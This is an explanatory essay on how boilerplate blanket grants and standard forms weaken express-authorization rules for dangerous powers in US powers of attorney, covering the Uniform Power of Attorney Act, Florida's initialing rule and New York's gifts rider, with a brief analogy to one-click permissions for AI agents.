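# How boilerplate blanket grants weaken express-authorization requirements, in powers of attorney and AI agent permissions

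## Powers of attorney and the acts that need express authority

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorizes another, the agent, to act for them, usually over money and property. In many US states, an agent may give away the principal's property or change who will inherit it only if the document expressly grants that power. A principal can meet this requirement without ever having thought about the power being granted. Suppose a 78-year-old widow fills in a standard form naming her son as agent. The form lists about twenty powers, including one to make gifts of any size to the agent or to others. She initials every line, because that seems to be how to complete the form, and signs it. Four years later she has dementia, and her son transfers her house to himself. The form contains the express grant that the law requires, with her initials beside it. It is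 much less clear that she ever decided to let him have the house, and because of her dementia, nobody can now find out by asking her.

The problem now also arises with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks using the user's own files and accounts. Users can often approve a long run of future actions with one setting, and it may be just as unclear what they meant to allow. Legislators and courts have struggled with that uncertainty in powers of attorney for decades.

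### Durable powers and the alternative of guardianship

The standard American text on powers of attorney is the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006). The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), a body of practicing lawyers, judges, legislators and law professors, drafted it as a model for the states to enact. The act defines a power of attorney as any written or electronic record that grants an agent authority to act in the principal's place, whatever the record is called. The agent need not be a lawyer and is usually a relative. Older statutes called the agent an "attorney in fact", but the act uses "agent" because the older term confused the public.

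At common law, an agent's authority ended when the principal lost mental capacity, which is when an elderly person most needs an agent. A durable power of attorney survives that loss. Virginia allowed durable powers by statute before NCCUSL added them to its Uniform Probate Code in 1969, and eventually all fifty states and the District of Columbia allowed them. The 2006 Act makes every power of attorney durable unless the document expressly provides otherwise. Its drafters assumed that most principals want durability "as a hedge against the need for guardianship".

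In a guardianship, a court finds that a person can no longer manage their affairs and appoints someone to do so. The proceeding costs money, takes time, and can remove legal rights the person is still able to exercise. *Financial Durable Powers of Attorney* (Dessin, 2010) describes the durable power as the flexible, cost-effective alternative. *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship* (Whitton, 2007) adds that it is more private, because no judge has to declare the principal incapable, and that the agent can take over as much or as little as the principal's condition requires. Whitton was the reporter for the 2006 Act, the academic who works with the committee on the text. NCCUSL first promoted durable powers for people whose assets were too modest to justify a trust or a guardianship, but the wealthy now use them too.

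### Why abuse is hard to see

The same privacy leaves the agent largely unsupervised. A principal with capacity can ask for accounts, object, or revoke the document. After the principal loses capacity, most states rely on someone else with legal standing to demand an accounting, but there may be no such person nearby, or none who knows that anything is wrong. Pennsylvania Fiduciary Litigation's *power of attorney abuse 2* (2009) lists three weaknesses that staff of the American Bar Association and of AARP, the organization for older Americans, identified as inherent in the instrument: the agent's broad control over property, the lack of outside oversight after incapacity, and unclear legal standards for the agent's duties.

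Whitton adds that the agent usually has actual authority to complete the exploitative transaction, and that the abuse lies in its purpose or in its departure from what the principal expected. In one of her examples, a principal authorizes gifts, including gifts to the agent, and expects him to keep giving equal yearly amounts to all her children or grandchildren, as she did. After she loses capacity, he favors his own branch of the family. In another, a mother holds joint accounts with each of her four children and lets the eldest change the survivorship terms in case a bank offers a better rate or one of the children dies. The eldest quarrels with a sibling and removes that sibling's share. A bank clerk who checked either transaction against the power of attorney would find nothing wrong.

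Nobody knows how common such cases are, since no national system tracked them when Whitton wrote. Lawyers who answered surveys reported few. In a 1996 survey by English and Wolff, 62 percent of respondents said that 1 percent or less of the powers of attorney they had prepared or knew about were misused, and the vast majority thought that the advantages far outweighed the risks. These figures deserve some caution because victims often do not report abuse, many live in isolation, and the abuser is typically a relative or caregiver. Lawyers also know most about documents that lawyers prepared, and Whitton notes that no study had yet compared abuse under those documents with abuse under ones that people signed without advice. The more recent law review article *It's Not Ok, Boomer*, however, argues that the profession clings to powers of attorney despite a high risk.

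### The list in section 201(a)

Section 201(a) of the 2006 Act lists the eight acts that can do the most damage. An agent may perform them only if the power of attorney "expressly grants the agent the authority" and no other agreement or instrument governing the property forbids it. The law will not infer these powers from general wording. US practitioners call them "hot powers", which the American Bar Association's *Power of Attorney Abuse* (2014), a set of training slides, describes as powers that tend to dissipate property or alter an estate plan.

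| Act that needs an express grant | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Create, amend, revoke or terminate an inter vivos trust (one that operates during the principal's life) | Move assets out of the principal's hands, or rewrite who receives them, without touching the will |
| Make a gift | Shrink the estate at once and leave less for the principal's own care |
| Create or change rights of survivorship | Send a joint account or a house to the surviving co-owner, whatever the will provides |
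| Create or change a beneficiary designation | Redirect life insurance or a retirement account to a different person at death |
| Delegate the agent's authority | Put a person whom the principal never chose in charge of the property |
| Waive the principal's right to benefit from a joint and survivor annuity, including a survivor benefit under a retirement plan | Cost the principal an income after a spouse's death |
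| Exercise fiduciary powers that the principal is free to delegate | Give the agent control of property that the principal manages for other people, for instance as a trustee |
| Disclaim property, including a power of appointment (a right to decide who receives certain property) | Refuse an inheritance, which then goes to the next in line |

A state can omit the last entry if its law already lets fiduciaries disclaim property. Several of the other entries cover acts that take effect outside the will. An agent who changes a beneficiary form or a survivorship term can undo an estate plan without changing the will, and the family may not find out until after the principal dies.

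The drafters said they required an express grant because of the risk these acts pose to the principal's property and estate plan. They were following states including California, Kansas, Missouri and Washington, whose legislatures already required one. The Act sets default limits on the amount of gifts but does not define the scope of the other seven acts. According to the official comment, the drafters expected principals to write their own restrictions on those acts, for example by confining a power over beneficiary designations to certain accounts.

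Express wording also matters in the Act's treatment of banks and other third parties. Agents often complained that banks refused to deal with them. The Act therefore protects a bank that accepts a notarized power of attorney in good faith. A bank that refuses one may face a court order and legal fees unless it has an excuse listed in the Act, such as having reported suspected abuse by the agent. In exchange, the drafters explain, the bank does not have to investigate the agent. To protect the principal, they relied instead on heightened requirements for granting dangerous powers, the agent's duties and liabilities, and a list of people who may ask a court to review the agent's conduct. Duties and court review mostly apply after the agent has acted. When the agent presents the document to a bank and the principal is absent or incapable, much of the protection therefore depends on the wording.

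Like all NCCUSL drafts, the Act binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. The District of Columbia's version, the D.C. Law Library's *Uniform Power of Attorney Amendment Act of 2022* (2022), lists among its purposes protecting principals from fraud and other abuse by agents. Michigan enacted its version in 2023. Representative Sarah Lightner introduced *2026 House Bill 5659* (2026) there in March 2026, which would let people sign and witness powers of attorney over live video.

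### The practitioner survey of 2002

Before the drafting began, state laws on gifts had diverged. *Crossing State Lines with Durable Powers* (Whitton, 2003) reports a study by NCCUSL's Joint Editorial Board for Uniform Trusts and Estates Acts, which found that only 20 jurisdictions mentioned gifts in their power of attorney statutes. States generally either required specific authorization for gifts or inferred the power to make them from any sufficiently broad grant.

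In 2002 the Board then surveyed practitioners about what the rule should be. It sent the survey to every state bar's probate and elder law sections, members of the American College of Trust and Estate Counsel, the leaders of two other professional groups, and specialist mailing lists. It received 371 responses from 44 jurisdictions. More than 70 percent of respondents agreed that a statute should require express authority to make gifts. More than 70 percent also agreed on each of ten other points, including default fiduciary duties for agents (legal duties to act loyally and carefully for the principal), safeguards against abuse, and sanctions for third parties who refuse to honor a valid document.

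This is fairly strong evidence of professional opinion, and it explains why the drafters could settle a question on which the states had split. But it supports only part of section 201(a), because the reported consensus concerned gifts. Whitton described restrictions on changing trusts and beneficiary designations in 2003 as "hot topics" that were still emerging. The respondents were also specialists, whose clients get advice before signing, and their opinion about what a statute should require is not evidence that express wording prevents abuse. They do not seem to have thought express wording sufficient by itself, since 89 percent also wanted interested persons to be able to ask a court to review the agent's conduct once the principal had lost capacity.

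### Wording and decision

An express grant names the particular power. It should establish both that the document includes the power, so that nobody has to guess whether "manage all my affairs" covers giving away the house, and that the principal decided to confer it. Whitton is referring to that decision when she calls the requirement a "safety valve" that should prompt lawyer and principal to consider whether the authority is advisable or necessary at all, and whether to limit it. The drafters similarly hope in their comment that the principal will "ideally" take advice before granting any power on the list.

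To make a real decision, the principal would have to ask whether the agent may benefit personally, which accounts or trusts the power should reach, and up to what amount. Whitton also raises the question of successor agents. Married couples commonly name each other first and their adult children second, and unlimited authority over gifts that suits a spouse may be unsuitable for a child who takes over later.

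Section 201(a) requires only express wording, not that the principal receive advice before granting the power. The Act's optional form is meant for lay people as well as lawyers, and the principal initials each of these powers on it after a printed warning. Under the Act's definition, a signature shows a present intent to authenticate or adopt the record, but a principal can adopt a whole record without having considered every line.

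A blanket grant is a single clause, mark or click that confers many or all powers at once, and so supplies the required wording without a decision about any one power. Initialing every line in one pass has the same effect, even though each line names its power separately. Under section 201(c), a grant of authority to do "all acts that a principal could do" does not confer the listed powers, so a blanket grant that recites them by name is more troublesome. Such a grant is also hard to recognize from the document alone, because a woman who has weighed all eight powers with her lawyer and wants her husband to hold every one may sign a document identical to that of the widow with the form.

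### Why principals still need these powers

The drafters chose not to bar agents from these acts altogether because such authority, "although risky", may be necessary to carry out the principal's plans. For example, a principal may need to give away part of her estate to qualify for Medicaid, the public program that pays for health and nursing care for people with few assets. By then she may be unable to make the gifts herself.

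A wealthy person may want yearly gifts to continue after incapacity so that less of the estate is taxable at death. If the agent had no authority to make these gifts, the Internal Revenue Service can treat them as revocable transfers, which the principal could have taken back, and count their value in the estate. Some courts inferred the authority from the circumstances, and legislatures in Alabama, Tennessee, Virginia and other states included it in general grants by default. Where the law requires express words, a family can't count on a court to infer the authority, so it is safer to state it in the document. Whitton therefore advised lawyers in 2003 to spell out the powers over gifts, trusts, pension plans and insurance policies if their clients might move between states, since omitting them could defeat an estate plan or a claim to public benefits.

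So a careful lawyer has good reason to include the powers that an abusive agent would want. If the lawyer leaves them out and one is needed later, the family may have to seek the guardianship that the document was supposed to avoid.

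## How standard forms turn a grant of power into a routine signature

A lawyer who includes these powers deliberately may still copy the wording from a template, and some principals sign a printed or downloaded form without seeing a lawyer. In both cases, someone who has never met the principal wrote the wording. What happens between the drafting and the signature determines whether it records a decision she made.

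### From a judge's approval to a free download

*The Durable Power of Attorney's Place in the Family of Fiduciary Relationships* (Boxx, 2001) describes the first national model act for durable powers, which NCCUSL proposed in 1964 for people with small property interests. The document had to state the principal's annual income and the property it covered, and the principal had to sign it in front of a judge, who approved it. It then went to the court clerk and into the county records. In their comments, the drafters expressed what Boxx calls the "quaint hope" that the judge would know the principal. Only five states adopted the model. The Uniform Probate Code of 1969 had only one short section on durable powers and none of these safeguards. In 1973 the State Bar of California suggested a notary or witnesses, "to impress the principal with the extensiveness of the power".

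Standard forms spread in the 1980s. NCCUSL published the Uniform Statutory Form Power of Attorney Act in 1988, and Whitton counted eleven official adoptions by 2007. Other states wrote their own forms. Before drafting the 2006 Act, NCCUSL found that eighteen jurisdictions had some kind of statutory form, which is a fill-in document whose text and effect the legislature has set. It cited that trend, and the number of other forms already available to the public, as its reasons for including a new form in the Act.

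In August 2025 Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, announced free fillable power of attorney forms written by the Kimble Center for Legal Drafting at Cooley Law School, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Fillable Power of Attorney Forms Now Available* (2025). The department's *AG Nessel Celebrates More Than 24,000 Downloads of Fillable Power of Attorney* (2026) reports that people downloaded them more than 24,000 times in the first year. Nessel argued that the law's safeguards work only if people can get the forms. That is a fair point, since many families would otherwise have no document at all. But the download count does not show whether anyone signed a form, who filled it in, or whether they took advice.

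### One initial for thirteen subjects

California still uses a version of the 1988 form, which FindLaw's *Uniform Statutory Form Power of Attorney* reproduces. Lines (A) to (M) list thirteen subjects, including real property, banking, insurance, retirement plans and taxes, and line (N) covers all of them. A principal who wants to grant everything is instructed to initial line (N) and ignore the rest, but one who wants to withhold a single subject has to initial the lines for the other twelve.

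Each label also stands for statutory text that the form does not print. NCCUSL carried most of the 1988 definitions into the 2006 Act, where the definition of "real property" has nine numbered paragraphs and includes authority to sell the principal's house, mortgage it or change the form of its title. Every subject comes with another ten incidental powers, such as hiring lawyers and settling claims. The California form warns in capitals that the powers are "broad and sweeping" and cites the sections of the code that explain them, but a principal has to look those sections up to know what she is initialing.

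Line (N) is a blanket grant, but it does not include every extraordinary, or "hot", power. Gifts are not among the thirteen subjects, and California is one of the states that require express words for them. The principal must write any additional powers on blank lines headed "special instructions", so a careless initial on line (N) will not authorize the agent to give the house away. This protection is weaker than it looks because anyone can copy a stock paragraph onto those lines.

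The 2006 Act calls for separate initials only on its optional form, so private templates can omit them. For example, a template might include a preprinted clause that lets the agent make gifts of any amount (including to the agent), amend or revoke any trust, and change any survivorship right or beneficiary designation. The clause names every power, and the principal adopts it with one signature on the last page.

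The clause could be even shorter, because section 202 of the Act lets a document grant authority by citing the section that describes it. Section 217 describes gifts. Read literally, a clause granting the authority in "sections 204 through 217" includes a limited power to make gifts, while one that stops at section 216 does not. A lay reader would probably not notice the difference, though a court might decide that a section number alone is not an express grant.

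### Filling in, explaining and notarizing

The person who obtains the form is sometimes the person who will gain power from it. Elder Abuse Spotlight's blog post *Do research before yielding financial power of attorney* (2008) describes a man called Bob whose daughter suggests that he sign a durable power of attorney in her favor. Bob sees no point in paying a lawyer "for a simple form", so he buys one himself at an office supply store and signs it before a notary. Bob is a composite of several real people, so his story shows one way these forms get signed but is not evidence of how often it happens. The forms in *Ferrara*, a New York case discussed later, also came from a shop.

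Nobody in Bob's story explains the form to him. *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest* (Whitton, 2013) includes a model of how a lawyer should explain it. A fictional lawyer, Pamela, goes through the extraordinary powers with a client named Douglas, including the danger that they could undo his estate plan. Douglas wants his wife to have unlimited authority over gifts and beneficiary designations, because the couple regularly adjust what each child will inherit to offset earlier help, such as a down payment or law school tuition. He does not want his eldest son, the successor agent, to have the same authority, because the son doesn't know what his siblings have received and he and his brother are rivals.

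Douglas clearly decides on each power. Yet Pamela leaves his reasons and expectations out of the document, because writing down every contingency would restrict his wife when circumstances changed. The evidence of his decision is therefore in Pamela's notes and the memories of the people who were in the room.

Whitton describes the appointment of an agent as a unilateral act, typically completed without the agent's participation and possibly without the agent's knowledge. Lawyers routinely recommend that principals discuss their expectations with their agents, but she found little evidence that they often do.

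The notary comes last and checks little. Under California's standard notary certificate, the notary verifies only the signer's identity, not the document's truthfulness, accuracy or validity. The 2006 Act then presumes that a notarized signature is genuine. Some states require more. According to Justia's *Power of Attorney Laws*, Arizona requires a witness who is not the agent, the agent's spouse or child, or the notary. An independent witness may notice that a principal is confused or under pressure, but has no particular reason to ask whether she has thought about gifts.

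Once a power of attorney is notarized, nobody is likely to discover a misunderstanding in time to correct it. *Powers of Attorney* (2018), a leaflet from the law firm Dutton Elder Law, points out that the sufficiency of a form "is usually tested only after it is too late". The firm sells the advice it recommends, but its point is sound because an agent often first needs a durable power when the principal can no longer sign a new one.

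### Why careful lawyers include everything

Lawyers have reason to draft broadly, because nobody knows at the signing whether Medicaid or tax planning will later require a particular power, and an unneeded power does no harm if the agent is honest.

Lawyers also worry that banks will reject an agent's authority. In the 2002 practitioner survey, 63 percent of respondents reported occasional difficulty in getting third parties to accept an agent's authority, and 17 percent reported frequent difficulty. A principal who still has capacity can sign the bank's own form. Practitioners told Whitton that if she has lost capacity, seeking a guardianship was usually quicker than suing the bank. Under the 2006 Act, a bank may refuse a document if it believes in good faith that the agent lacks authority for the transaction. A cautious employee has more reason to doubt that authority when the clause is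 narrow or unusual than when it names the transaction.

Some states give lawyers another reason to use the official text unaltered. When Whitton wrote, Alaska and New York penalized third parties for unreasonably refusing a power of attorney only if it was a properly executed statutory form. Before Maryland had a statutory form, each law firm generally used its own document, according to Selzer Gurvitch's *Maryland Has a New Statutory Form Personal Financial Power of Attorney*. The firm now says the legislature has "blessed" the statutory forms as binding on banks and other third parties. A lawyer who tailors the wording may give up some of that protection against refusal.

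Leaving powers out may also protect the principal less than expected. Whitton cites a practitioner's warning that even a clear ban on gifts cannot stop an abusive agent from taking the property. She adds that most financial exploitation involves no fiduciary, as when relatives use the victim's bank card, add themselves to an account or pressure the victim into signing a deed. English and Wolff, who ran the 1996 survey of lawyers, warned that if durable powers became hard to use, the public would turn to other devices that might be easier to abuse.

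This is a good reason to have the powers available, but a weaker reason to include them by default. A ban on gifts may not stop a thief, but it makes the theft easier to prove and gives a bank grounds to refuse a transfer. A template that grants every power to whoever is serving would also have missed the distinction Douglas drew between his wife and his son. The lawyer probably also has an incentive to include the powers, since the family can see that the lawyer omitted a necessary power but will mostly blame the agent for abusing an unnecessary one.

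### Evidence on unread terms

No experiment seems to have measured how closely people read a power of attorney before signing it. The nearest evidence concerns consumer contracts. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. They were testing the theory that a small group of careful readers is enough to keep sellers' terms fair. Only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those who did left before they could have read more than a small part of it.

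In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. A "quick join" option let them accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74 percent took it. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read. All the students saw the terms of service, which required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. They spent an average of 51 seconds on that page, and 98 percent missed the clause.

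Later work suggests that the layout of a choice matters too. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the cookie notices on a German website in experiments with more than 80,000 visitors. More people accepted tracking when the notice offered a single yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. The California form has both kinds of choice on one page and includes a recommendation to use the single mark when granting every power.

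A principal signing a power of attorney probably reads more than the students in these studies did, so the figures should not be applied directly to powers of attorney. Someone joining a social network has little at stake and expects to join dozens more, while most people sign few powers of attorney and know that the document is important. A principal must also at least write in the agent's name and mark some lines, and a lawyer may be sitting beside her. The studies still show that ordinary adults will accept startling terms on a form they regard as routine, so a signature alone is poor evidence that the signer knew about any particular clause.

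### Blanket assent

Contract lawyers have long disagreed about what such a signature means. Karl Llewellyn, the American legal scholar who led the drafting of the Uniform Commercial Code, gave an influential answer in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). He argued that a customer who signs a standard form specifically agrees only to the few terms the parties bargained over and to the general type of transaction. The customer gives a "blanket assent" to the form's other terms, provided they are not unreasonable or indecent and do not undercut the bargain.

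In a power of attorney, the specific agreement under Llewellyn's theory would be that a son may manage his mother's affairs if she cannot. Her blanket assent would easily cover clauses on record-keeping or hiring an accountant. It is hard to see how it could cover a clause that lets him give himself her house, since that defeats the purpose of having him look after her property. The theory thus supports treating most of a form as binding while leaving the extraordinary powers in doubt. Yet a preprinted clause can satisfy section 201(a) even if the signer gave it only blanket assent.

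In *Boilerplate* (2013), Margaret Jane Radin objects to the theory itself. She argues that people cannot consent to terms they do not know exist, and that calling their ignorance "blanket assent" stretches the idea of agreement until it no longer means a voluntary choice. In her view, firms can then use mass forms to remove rights that a legislature gave to everyone. Her argument fits imperfectly here because she is criticizing companies that write terms in their own favor, while a legislature or law school gains nothing if an agent takes the principal's house. It applies with more force when the agent supplies the form. It also applies to an express-authorization rule when a template already contains the authorization, because the principal loses the legislature's protection without having decided to give it up.

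Randy Barnett argues in *Consenting to Form Contracts* (2002) that people can knowingly agree to be bound by terms they have not read, much as someone can promise to do whatever a sealed envelope instructs, as long as the contents are not radically unexpected. A principal might likewise tell her lawyer to give her husband every power that could prove useful. That is a real decision even if she never learns the name of each power, but it relies on the lawyer's judgment, and Bob had no lawyer. A principal who has lost capacity is also in a worse position than an ordinary customer, because she can no longer read the terms and object.

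### Records of abuse

If routine grants lead to more abuse than considered ones, case records might show the difference. Bolkan, Teaster and colleagues (2020), in *Abuse of Vulnerable Older Adults by Designated Surrogate Decision Makers*, collected more than 400 substantiated cases in six US counties from adult protective services, the public agencies that investigate mistreatment of vulnerable adults. Of the perpetrators, 47 percent held or claimed authority to make decisions for the victim. About 85 percent of that group, or roughly 40 percent of all perpetrators, appear to have held powers of attorney. These figures don't show how many agents abuse their powers, or whether the documents came from forms.

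A lawyer's involvement does not guarantee a sound document either. Crittenden, Bobitt and colleagues (2023), in *Power of Attorney Factors and Conditions Influencing Elder Family Financial Exploitation*, interviewed 31 members of 24 families in which a relative had exploited an older person. They complained of secrecy about the arrangements and of lawyers who seemed incompetent or had conflicts of interest with the agents. The interviews cannot establish how often lawyers fail, because the study included only families that had suffered exploitation and relied on unhappy relatives' impressions of the lawyers.

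Neither study compares documents made with a lawyer's advice to documents made without it, a comparison Whitton found missing in 2007. A useful comparison would require data on how many documents of each kind people sign and how many end in abuse. It would also have to account for differences between the principals, since those who pay for advice may have more money to steal and more relatives watching. Without such a comparison, the claim that forms cause more abuse is plausible but unproven.

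### An illustration: how much the initials prove

An observer can still calculate how much evidence a set of initials provides. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that a form has a line for gifts. Of the principals who have considered a gift power and want it, 95 percent initial the line. Of those who never considered it, 90 percent initial the line anyway, because they are initialing everything. The initials then multiply the odds that a principal made a real decision by 95/90, or about 1.06. For an observer who thought the two kinds of principal equally common, the probability of a real decision would rise from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

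A blank line would be more informative than a completed one. Only 5 percent of the principals who want the power leave the line blank, compared with 10 percent of those who never considered the power, so a blank line halves the odds that the principal wants it.

| Want the power and initial | Never considered it and initial | Effect of initials on the odds | Chance of a real decision, starting from 50% |
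|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | × 1.06 | 51% |
| 95% | 50% | × 1.9 | 66% |
| 80% | 20% | × 4 | 80% |

The value of the initials as evidence depends mainly on how many people mark the line without thinking. A legislature could reduce that number by making the step harder, for instance by requiring the principal to write the amount and the recipients by hand. Some principals who want to grant the power would then fail to complete the step properly. In the last row of the table, the initials are much better evidence, but one in five principals who want their agent to have the power do not grant it, and some of their families may later need a guardianship.

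## Initialing rules and New York's separate gifts rider

Some legislatures have tried to make the principal stop and think while signing. They usually do this with an initialing rule, which gives the agent a power only if the principal signs or initials beside it. The uniform form has a line to initial for each extraordinary power, and Florida does not recognize such a power without the mark. New York went further and for almost twelve years required a second document, signed before witnesses. It dropped this requirement in 2021 after lawyers complained that the document confused their clients and that people routinely signed it incorrectly.

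### Two lists on the uniform form

Section 301 of the 2006 Act contains a model form with two lists of powers. The first, headed "Grant of General Authority", has thirteen subjects, such as real property, banking and taxes, followed by a line marked "All Preceding Subjects", which a principal can initial to grant all thirteen. NCCUSL explains in its comment that the form includes this line because many principals want their agent to have comprehensive authority over day-to-day affairs.

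The second list contains the eight acts from section 201(a) and has no line for granting them all at once. Above the list, the form states that the agent may not do any of these acts unless the principal has initialed that act. It also warns her that the acts could significantly reduce her property or change who receives it at her death, and tells her to initial only the powers she wants to give. The drafters wanted separate initials to make the principal aware of the significance of each grant and to "minimize the risk that those actions might be authorized inadvertently".

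This layout prevents a likely accident, in which a principal in a hurry initials "All Preceding Subjects", signs, and unknowingly gives her agent power to make gifts or change her beneficiaries. Even if she also initials every line in the second list, section 217, which the gift line refers to, limits gifts to each recipient to the annual federal gift tax exclusion ($19,000 in 2026) unless she writes something different under "Special Instructions". The form alone would not let the widow's son take her house as a gift. But the form sets no such limit on the other lines. If she initialed the one for beneficiary designations, he could name himself on her life insurance, whatever the policy was worth, subject only to his duties as her agent.

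The form is optional, since section 301 provides only that a document in substantially this form "may be used". Section 201(a) requires an express grant but does not mention initials. A template with a preprinted clause can therefore leave out both the initials and the caution. The drafters put their main precaution against inadvertent grants in an optional part of the Act because they saw the Act primarily as a set of default rules that preserve the principal's freedom to choose.

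### Vermont's line for benefit to the agent

On the uniform form, initials alone do not let an agent who is not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant use her property to benefit himself or anyone he has to support. The principal must include that authority in the Special Instructions, which are blank lines, so someone has to write it out. A principal initialing her way down a column is unlikely to do that by accident, although a caregiver helping her with the form could dictate the wording.

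Vermont made this authority a line to initial. The form in FindLaw's *Vermont Statutory Form Power of Attorney* has fifteen lines of specific authority, the first of which lets an agent who is not a close relative acquire an interest in the principal's property by gift, survivorship, beneficiary designation or other means. The printed line can help a principal who wants her unmarried partner to benefit but doesn't realize that she would otherwise need a special instruction. But a neighbor or paid caregiver can now obtain the same authority if the principal initials one more line in a long column. The column also covers digital accounts, copyright royalties and a particular type of deed, and a principal with fifteen lines to initial probably gives each less thought than she would give to eight.

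The form is also inconsistent. A paragraph below the list keeps the uniform wording, which bars an unrelated agent from benefiting unless the principal has included that authority in the Special Instructions. If a principal initials the first line but writes nothing in the Special Instructions, that line and the paragraph conflict, and a court would have to choose between them, possibly after the principal had lost the capacity to explain what she meant.

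### Florida's condition on every document

In Florida, whichever form the principal uses, an agent may exercise any of seven powers only if the principal signed or initialed next to that power. The rule is in section 709.2202 of the state's statutes, reproduced in the Florida Senate's *Authority that requires separate signed enumeration* (2025). The seven powers include making gifts, creating a trust, changing survivorship rights, changing beneficiaries and amending an existing trust, which is also subject to a condition concerning the trust document. The rule covers powers of attorney signed on or after October 1, 2011.

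A preprinted clause that lists every power above a single signature might satisfy section 201(a) of the uniform Act, but in Florida it would grant none of the seven powers. Florida's rule would not help the widow, because she initialed every line.

Some principals are physically unable to write their initials seven times. Florida lets a notary write them at the principal's direction. The notary must make each mark in the presence of the principal and two disinterested witnesses, and add a statement below it explaining who wrote it. The procedure is slow, but the principal still has to deal with each power separately.

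If a Florida resident signs a power of attorney and a witness takes part remotely, the document cannot grant any of the seven powers, even if it is valid for everything else. The statute gives no reason, but a witness on a video call may be unable to see who is standing behind the camera or telling the principal where to sign.

The initialing rule has a gap, because an agent with ordinary banking authority needs no additional initials to deposit money into or withdraw it from a joint account, or an account that passes to a named person at death. Suppose a mother has two equal accounts, one payable at her death to her daughter and the other to her son. If the daughter is the agent and pays every nursing home bill from her brother's account, he may inherit nothing, even though she has used no power that requires initials. The legislature could hardly require initials for each withdrawal, because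 agents need these accounts to pay bills. Instead, it provided that the agent's duties to the principal still apply and that the bank has no duty to ask whether a withdrawal is appropriate.

### Missing marks in court

Other states have required initials for fewer powers. *Power of Attorney Does Not Always Avoid Conservatorship*, an article about a 2001 Nebraska decision, reports that an Arizona agent could make gifts only if the document clearly stated that authority and the principal had separately initialed it.

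In *Torres v. Torres* (2006), the California Court of Appeal applied such a rule strictly. The principal, Josephine, had a statutory form with an X instead of her initials on the line for granting powers. California law treats a statutory form as legally sufficient only if it is "properly completed", and the court held that this one was not. It noted that the legislature had permitted certain departures from the form's wording, but not another mark in place of initials. The court also rejected the idea that the requirement was mere formalism.

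There is a good practical argument for the court's position, because anybody can write an X and it is nearly impossible to tell afterwards who did. Initials offer some handwriting to examine, although two or three letters give an expert little to compare. But a principal who is used to ticking boxes may write an X when she intends to grant the power, and a strict rule treats her the same as a principal whose relative added the mark.

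An initialing rule also helps a challenger only when initials are missing. If every line has initials, the challenger has to argue something else, such as incapacity, fraud, undue influence or a breach of the agent's duties. Showing that the principal initialed the lines without thinking is usually not enough to invalidate the document.

### New York's form before the rider

New York tried several of these devices before it turned to a separate document, according to the New York State Law Revision Commission's *Recommendation on Proposed Revisions to the General Obligations Law Powers of Attorney* (2007). The commission had also recommended the original statutory form of 1948, which gave the agent every listed power that the principal did not cross out. The form's drafters already worried about dishonest agents, and they relied on a printed notice to make it difficult to use the form without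 having "consciously faced the risk".

In 1994, after public hearings on financial exploitation, the legislature reversed the default, requiring a principal to initial each power she wanted to give. Two years later it allowed her to list all the powers on one line instead. Critics of the 1994 rule had pointed out that some disabled principals could not initial every line. Florida later addressed a similar difficulty by providing a notary's help to those who needed it, but New York's shortcut was available to every principal, including those who could initial each line.

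New York's 1996 amendments, which introduced a blanket grant, also added a power to make gifts to the principal's parents, spouse and descendants, up to $10,000, then the annual federal exclusion. The commission thought a principal could easily overlook the gift power, which was the thirteenth of sixteen items on the form. The powers over insurance and retirement benefits were even easier to misunderstand. Both could include changing beneficiaries, but their labels didn't indicate this, and a principal might think she was only letting her agent buy more insurance.

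The commission cited adult protective services files, court decisions and more than a dozen newspaper reports as evidence that abuse had continued after the reforms of the 1990s. In one report, prosecutors charged a niece and grandniece with taking $1.4 million from a 93-year-old woman. In another, a home health aide with a power of attorney had sold a woman's car and was selling her house.

These cases show that the problem was real, but they provide little evidence about whether initialing had worked. The commission did not count cases before and after 1994, and the single line had undone much of the 1994 rule within two years. Many of the reports also describe outright theft. An agent who withdraws $85,000 under a general banking power and keeps it is stealing whether or not the principal initialed a line for gifts, so that agent could easily have ignored a stricter rule about gifts.

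### The rider of 2009

The commission wanted principals to remain able to authorize gifts, but it wanted each such grant to be "knowing and willing". It proposed moving the gift powers from the ordinary form to a separate "major gifts rider", which the principal would sign with two witnesses, as with a will. The commission reasoned that an agent with these powers could redirect as much property as a will, or more, because an agent can also change who receives life insurance and retirement accounts. It had a recent example in *Ferrara*, in which a nephew used an enlarged gift power to transfer about $820,000 of his uncle's property to himself.

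The legislature adopted the rider in a 2008 act. According to the New York State Bar Association, strong lobbying then delayed the start from March 1 to September 1, 2009. Justia's *Certain Gift Transactions; Formal Requirements; Statutory Form* (2020) preserves the rules as they stood shortly before repeal. Without a rider, the agent could make gifts of no more than $500 a year in total. A principal who used the statutory form and wanted to let her agent make larger gifts, including gifts to himself, had to meet eight requirements:

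1. Use a rider with the statutory wording, in type of at least twelve points.
2. Initial the line marked "SGR", for statutory gifts rider, on the main form.
3. Initial the rider beside the kind of gifts she wanted to allow.
4. Initial it again beside the grant for gifts to the agent, and identify the agent and any limits.
5. Sign and date the rider.
6. Acknowledge her signature before a notary.
7. Have two witnesses sign, neither of whom the document named as a possible recipient of gifts. The notary could be one of them.
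8. Sign the rider at the same time as the main form.

A lawyer could write a document instead of using the official form, but its gift provisions needed similar formalities. The word "gift" was broad enough to cover opening joint accounts, changing insurance and retirement beneficiaries, and creating or revoking a trust.

The main form still allowed a blanket grant of all other powers. In a copy that Vera House (2018) used in a conference workshop on elder abuse, the principal can grant all the powers from (A) to (O) by initialing line (P). Under "Modifications," the form states that the principal cannot use that section to authorize gifts and must complete the rider instead. Like the uniform form, New York's was quick to complete for everyday powers and slower for dangerous ones, but New York made the slower procedure compulsory.

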